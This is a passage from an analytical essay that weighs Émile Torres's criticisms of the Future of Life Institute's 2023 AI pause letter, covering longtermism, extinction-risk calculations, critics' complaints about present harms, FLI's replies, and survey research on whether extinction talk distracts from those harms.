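FLI's later position is a better test. On 22 October 2025, five days after the date of Torres's review, it launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the text in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the ban should not be lifted before there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that the signatories included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. These signatories are unlikely to be transhumanists, but, as in 2023, the list of signatories is weak evidence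 of what the writers want.

The condition about scientific consensus supports Torres, because it is close to MIRI's wish to build superintelligence once it is safe. The condition about the public fits Torres's argument less well. If creating posthumans were a moral duty, as Torres says longtermists believe, it would be strange to let the public block it indefinitely. FLI might have added this condition for tactical reasons, but as written, the statement allows for superintelligence never being built. The statement is also much more restrictive than a six-month pause, so Torres's 2023 label of "moderate" no longer describes FLI very well.

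Torres wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence. They think nobody could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. In the Truthdig review, they support this with an argument from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who signed the pause letter and says that no one can build a "perpetual safety device".

### Who started the race

Torres is largely right about Tallinn and Musk, who helped DeepMind and OpenAI get started. AI companies were also well represented among the signatories. Three prominent signatories worked at DeepMind, and Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which made image generators.

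Several of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed explained the race differently, blaming competition. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at Michigan, said that the large companies feared a winner-take-all contest. Tegmark has blamed "Moloch", a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem that people in these circles use for destructive pressures that nobody chose. This explanation is convenient for FLI, since one of its founders was among the people who chose to invest. But competition probably explains the speed of development in 2023 better than ideology does. For example, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today" when he was launching a search engine. Torres's history is more useful for explaining why DeepMind and OpenAI existed.

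Gebru has made a more pointed accusation, that Musk announced his own AI company the day after the letter came out, but the dates don't support it. Musk registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, almost three weeks before the letter became public. Newspapers reported this in mid-April, and he formally announced xAI in July. The real sequence is no more flattering to him, because he had already registered an AI company when the letter appeared with his name on it. Signatories who knew nothing about the company have a reason to feel misled, but this has little bearing on whether they were right to want a pause.

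### Whether fear of extinction requires longtermism

According to Torres, longtermists think an AI catastrophe would be bad mainly because it would prevent future people from existing, and less because it would kill eight billion people. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that, given a 1 per cent chance of 10⁵² future lives, reducing the risk by even 10⁻²⁰ is worth 10³⁰ lives.

He also gave a version without space travel or digital people. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives.

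But a much simpler calculation, which counts only people now alive, also gives a reason to worry. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion of them, the expected toll is 80 million deaths. A policy that lowered the risk to 0.9 per cent would save eight million lives in expectation. James Koppel, one of the signatories in Struckman and Kupiec's study, reasoned similarly. He was extremely worried about extinction and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was enough reason not to pursue powerful AI.

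Counting future people changes the conclusion when the probabilities are tiny. Bostrom's risk reduction of 10⁻²⁰ would save less than a billionth of one life among people alive today, so only the far future could make it worth pursuing. At 1 per cent, the case for acting doesn't need the far future. The people Torres has in mind generally give much higher figures. Torres reports that Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about one in ten, and that Yudkowsky puts the chance of annihilation above 95 per cent.

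Torres's own philosophy also shows that a person can reject longtermism entirely and still want to stop AI from killing everyone. Their 2025 paper distinguishes between going extinct, the process of everyone dying, and being extinct, the state that follows. Longtermists think both are bad and usually that the second is far worse. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that only the first is bad, because it involves suffering and cuts lives short. They still think we have very strong reasons to prevent it.

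Torres has changed their mind about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. In 2019 they warned in *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence* that total annihilation could be the default outcome if we failed to solve the problem of controlling AGI. By the end of June 2023, in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, they had come to think that nobody had a plausible account of how an AGI could do this. In October 2025 they agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence probably would kill everyone, but thought that nobody was close to building one.

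The 2023 Truthdig article also contains Torres's best argument against calculations of this kind. Suppose someone tells you that the universe will explode the next time you sneeze. The stakes are so high that multiplying them by any probability above zero may lead you to conclude that you should never sneeze again. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰. It is a problem for the 1 per cent figure only if that figure has no better support than the warning about sneezing. Whether it has better support is a question about AI, not about anyone's ideology. The 1 per cent is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real probability.

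Longtermism does make a practical difference when preventing extinction would require great sacrifices. Torres cites a study suggesting that three billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If we count only the living, that war would be more than half as bad as extinction. If we also count 10⁵² future lives, it would be far less bad than extinction, as long as the survivors could rebuild. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that there should be enough survivors to reproduce and feed themselves, because then there was "still a chance of reaching the stars someday". That is longtermist reasoning, and Torres is right to find it frightening. But FLI was asking a handful of companies to delay some training runs for six months, a request that can be justified without appealing to 10⁵² future lives.

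### Whether a proposal's origins count against it

The best reason to set FLI's beliefs aside is that people with opposite beliefs can want the same thing. Torres wants a permanent ban on superintelligence out of love for our species, while Yudkowsky wants to stop building it now so that a better kind can exist later. If stopping is a good idea, Yudkowsky's agreement doesn't make it a bad one. For the same reason, Vardi could sign a letter he mostly disagreed with, because he was endorsing a public call for caution and not its authors' hopes for the next billion years.

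The best reason to consider the letter's origins is that FLI left much for others to decide. Laboratories and "independent experts" would write the safety protocols, and somebody would have to judge when the effects of powerful AI were likely to be "positive". A transhumanist might see the gradual replacement of *Homo sapiens* as positive, while Torres would see it as the catastrophe to be avoided. They could both support the pause for years and discover this disagreement only when someone proposed ending it.

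This gives critics a good reason to ask who would choose the experts and what those experts want for humanity. It is a weaker reason to oppose the pause, because without one the laboratories would keep building, and the people who run them have their own ideas about what counts as positive. Torres thinks many of those people are TESCREALists too.

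## Present harms and the public dispute with FLI

Torres's complaint about present harms is easier to check than the claims about ideology because it mostly concerns what the letter contains. Torres gave Popular Science the example of the pay of OpenAI's Kenyan contractors. Time magazine had reported in January 2023 that these workers, employed by a firm called Sama, took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour for reading and labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and torture.

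Torres is right about the text. In the letter, FLI didn't mention these workers, biased decisions, or the energy that large models consume. It did ask about propaganda and lost jobs, but as choices that society still faced, and it described no harm that AI had already caused.

The omission is harder to interpret as evidence about FLI, because the letter was short and several of its demands, such as auditing and legal liability, would help people whom AI systems are harming now. FLI's other statements and actions therefore matter too.

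### The researchers FLI cited

Torres had allies with a more personal grievance, which was about how FLI had used their work. The first work cited in the letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to probability without understanding them. They warned about the energy such models use, the prejudices in huge and poorly documented training data, and readers who mistake fluent text for thought. FLI cited the paper as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks.

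Bender answered in a Twitter thread as the letter was spreading. She wrote that the paper's concerns were about "concentration of power in the hands of people", the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the natural world and to the supply of reliable information, and never about AI being too powerful. She agreed with FLI about watermarks and liability, but wanted the law to make clear that people and companies are liable. To her, the letter's phrase "AI-caused harm" made it sound as if nobody had decided to deploy these systems.

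On Friday 31 March, all four authors replied together in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They said that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and that the letter did not address worker exploitation, "massive data theft", the flood of synthetic media or the concentration of power in a few hands. They liked some of FLI's recommendations. In a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they noted that they had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good ideas.

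Critics of the letter also argued that calling a program a "digital mind" encourages people to trust what it produces, and that people may blame the program when something goes wrong, although a company chose to build and sell it. This objection does not depend on whether anyone at FLI is a longtermist.

Bender and her co-authors made most of the case about present harms, much of it in 2021. Torres contributed the history, in which longtermists promoted AGI, helped start the race to build it and then became afraid of it. The two arguments overlap in one passage of the statement, where the four describe FLI as a longtermist organisation broadly aligned with a future of enhanced posthumans, space colonies and trillions of digital people. Gebru was writing a paper with Torres at the time, so it is hard to tell who got this description from whom.

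Torres and the four authors disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about why the race is happening. In a statement that PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also covered, the four attributed the race to decisions driven by "the profit motive". Torres thinks profit explains only part of it. If the four are right, governments could slow the race by regulating companies, whatever the engineers believe about posthumans.

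Other researchers also objected. Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work FLI had also cited, had argued that existing AI could already influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats, and could worsen those threats without human-level intelligence. If she is right, some present harms are also existential risks, and campaigners would not always have to choose between addressing one and addressing the other.

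The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made the accusation of distraction most directly. In a tweet that Techdirt reproduced, he accepted that the long-term concerns were valid but said people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention from present harms. He also worried that the letter would lead companies to lock down their models further, making security problems harder for outsiders to fix.

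### FLI's answers

FLI published its FAQ on the same day as the four authors' statement. FLI answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether the letter meant it wasn't concerned about present harms. It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage, and called the near and distant problems "not mutually exclusive".

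FLI also said it had supported the risk-management framework of the US standards agency NIST, action by the Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI, the European Union's AI Act and proposed liability directive, and arms control for autonomous weapons. NIST had released its framework in January 2023, so FLI didn't take up that cause to answer its critics. This is fairly good evidence that FLI cared about more than extinction, but it doesn't show how much money or staff time each cause received.

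FLI responded to the charge of hype by saying that AI could hurt people whether or not AGI was coming. Researchers had shown in 2022 that a model for designing medicines could also design biochemical weapons, and someone had recently died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. Critics had said the letter lacked examples like this death. If FLI had included it, Torres could not have said that the letter ignored existing harm, though the complaint about Kenya would remain.

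Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He called the suspicion that Musk was trying to slow down a competitor "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Reuters later corrected its article to call the Musk Foundation a major donor to FLI, not the primary one. Tegmark responded to the researchers' complaints by saying that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter.

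That is a reasonable rule, but it doesn't justify FLI's use of "Stochastic Parrots". FLI cited the paper in a sentence about the risks of systems with human-competitive intelligence. "Stochastic Parrots" does show that language models pose serious risks, but it argues that they have no such intelligence.

FLI set out its proposals more fully in *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023), published on 12 April. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists the paper's seven recommendations, which include outside audits, national AI agencies, liability for harm, and measures against leaks of AI models. The same month, Jones (2023), in *Don't Look Up!*, an FLI newsletter, recommended the annual report of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, for its treatment of concentrated power. He also pointed readers to news that those companies were cutting their AI ethics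 staff. FLI would hardly have sent this newsletter to its 27,000 subscribers if it were trying to draw attention away from such problems.

### Where the demands overlapped

The two sides' proposals were closer than their language.

| Issue | FLI, March and April 2023 | The "Stochastic Parrots" authors, 31 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic media | Watermarks, and standards for managing AI-generated content | People should always know when they are looking at synthetic media |
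| Audits | Mandatory third-party auditing and certification | Rules that force companies to be transparent, with no separate demand for audits |
| Liability | Legal liability for harm that AI causes | Builders answer for what their products put out |
| Labour | Concern about lost jobs, but no demand about the people who prepare data | Regulation to prevent exploitative labour practices |
| Training data | Not among the seven recommendations | Companies must document and disclose it |
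| Computing power | Tracking, and regulated access | No demand |
| Pause | At least six months for the largest training runs | No demand, but regulation now |

The authors' wording on disclosure and accountability comes from *Ethicists fire back at AI pause letter* (2023), first published on TechCrunch. They don't mention audits there, but researchers in their field generally favour them. In a separate statement that year, the executive committee of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, wrote that its members' research already showed how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems. Seth Lazar, who has criticised Torres's history of AI, was on the committee.

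The sides differed over labour, data and computing power. People who think the harm comes from how a company makes and sells its product will want to inspect its contracts and training data, while those who fear what a future system might do will want to know who has enough chips to build one. A government could do both, but it would need different inspectors for each.

Their agreement on liability is also weaker than it looks. In a September interview, *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Tegmark said the law should make a company liable if its AI system "kills a lot of people or causes massive harm". Neither an underpaid contractor nor someone refused a loan by a biased program could use such a law. Tegmark plainly wanted to prevent "lesser disasters" as well, but partly because, he said, doing so would instil a culture of safety and give us time to prepare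 for bigger ones.

In the same interview, Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. That makes the critics' complaint about emphasis more serious. If the letter was meant chiefly to start a public conversation, its omissions matter more than they would in a technical proposal to a handful of laboratories.

### Torres and FLI

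The introduction to *An odd and peculiar ideology*, a 2023 interview with the German news site netzpolitik, describes Torres as a former FLI writer and former research assistant to Ray Kurzweil. In November 2022, Politico had published Torres's account of the break with FLI. According to Torres, FLI dropped them and removed their articles from its website after Torres came to favour a moratorium on AI development and suggested one.

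FLI doesn't seem to have given its own version in public, so there is no way to check whether the moratorium was the reason. If Torres is right, FLI parted with a writer over an idea similar to the pause it called for a few months after the Politico article. Torres objected to FLI's reasons for the pause and to what the 2023 letter left out, and their story makes it unlikely that they objected to the pause itself.

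In the interview, Torres argues that the reasons matter because longtermism "can make current problems that are not 'existential' look very trivial". Bostrom had described the Second World War, the AIDS pandemic and the 1918 influenza as "mere ripples on the great sea of life" when one looks at humanity's whole future. Torres fears that someone who thinks this way about tens of millions of deaths will not spend much time on wages in Nairobi. That worry is plausible for a strict longtermist, but FLI's support for the AI Act counts somewhat against it as a prediction about FLI.

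The dispute between Torres and FLI was indirect. Torres criticised the letter on social media and in the press in spring 2023, but no exchange with FLI staff can be traced. FLI addressed its critics in general, and neither its FAQ nor Tegmark's comments to Reuters mention Torres.

Torres's best-documented post of that spring was about a different text, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 30 May that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, was another researcher cited in the pause letter, and he had defended the letter to Reuters. According to Goudarzi (2023), the statement's more than 350 signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

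Torres responded the same day. In the lightly edited version in HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023), they wrote that "extinction would directly affect the elite, which is why they care about mitigating risks", while risks that harm marginalised people without causing extinction "don't get signatures like this". Torres argued that marginalised groups lose either way, because if AGI kills everyone, they die too, and if the money goes on preventing hypothetical disasters, "they'll continue to be ignored".

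The remark about signatures is partly true. FAccT's statement on existing harms drew more than 250 signatories, but they came from its own research community, not the heads of the leading laboratories. The remark about motives complicates Torres's larger theory. If powerful people fear extinction because it would kill them, longtermism isn't needed to explain their fear.

Torres's argument about money assumes that money spent on preventing extinction would otherwise have gone to addressing present harms. That may sometimes be true, but a marginalised person with reason to fear both would want to know how much each kind of work costs and how likely it is to succeed, and Torres's post doesn't compare them.

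FLI also responded that day, in *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023). It complained that there had been "no hint of a pause" and said that AI under proper control could bring "a very long age of abundance and human flourishing". That claim is more sweeping than anything in the March letter and closer to the utopian language Torres had been warning about, though the response does not mention posthumans.

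### Whether talk of extinction distracts

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi split participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and the control group read no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how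 large their impact would be.

People in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines about extinction made existential risks seem more plausible, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. Ratings of immediate harms mostly didn't fall, which is evidence against the claim that such headlines distract people from those harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher than the control group did.

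In the second experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered the impact participants expected from immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051, against 0.05). They found no such drop in the larger third experiment. Their conclusion that there was no consistent evidence of distraction is therefore fairer than their title, which flatly denies any distraction. Hoes also qualified the claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

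The experiments are good evidence that a reader can worry about extinction and still worry about bias. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, since each participant read a few items in one sitting. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so its answers can't show what people would have thought without that news.

A bigger limitation is that a questionnaire doesn't make participants choose between risks. They can rate two risks nine out of ten, but a foundation has to divide limited money and a legislature limited time. A survey of the public can't settle the question of resources that Torres raised in the 30 May post, or Narayanan's accusation that people were using these concerns strategically.

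The evidence about funding is suggestive at best. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, says in a position paper that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That figure doesn't show what the foundation would have funded otherwise. A donor close to Effective Altruism might have spent the money on malaria nets instead, in which case researchers on algorithmic bias lost no funding.

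Gebru described a more direct harm in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation with Torres. For years, she said, people in AI could avoid those who talked about saving humanity from superintelligence, but these people had since become prominent in the field's funding and its largest companies. She felt they were "actually preventing me from doing my job". This is the experience of one researcher with a stake in the dispute, but a survey of the public would miss this kind of harm.

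Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* that AI companies put off regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. He compares them to the American cigarette makers who met in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. The comparison fits the May statement, in which company heads endorsed a priority without committing themselves to anything, but it fits the pause letter poorly because FLI asked those companies to stop their most important work and accept outside audits.

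There are signs that concern about speculative AI risks can both draw attention away from present harms and help address them. In March 2024 a coalition including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen wrote to the US commerce secretary about NIST's new AI Safety Institute. Data & Society's *Ensuring AI Safety Begins with Addressing Algorithmic Harms Now* (2024) explains that the groups were responding to a focus on speculative risks among some people in industry and government. The coalition's letter shows that experienced campaigners feared a distraction, but not that NIST had neglected anything. But Jones reported that the pause letter had spurred twelve members of the European Parliament to call for tailored rules on large AI models and more democratic oversight. FLI had good reason to advertise its influence, but such rules can also protect people from harms unrelated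 to extinction.

FLI has since worked on issues closer to those its critics raise. In 2026 it ran an $8 million advertising campaign aimed, Energy Daily reports, at voters in five states where FLI said people were already feeling AI's economic impact. That March it began working with Florida's government on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Neither project addresses Torres's original example, the pay of the people who filter AI systems' output.
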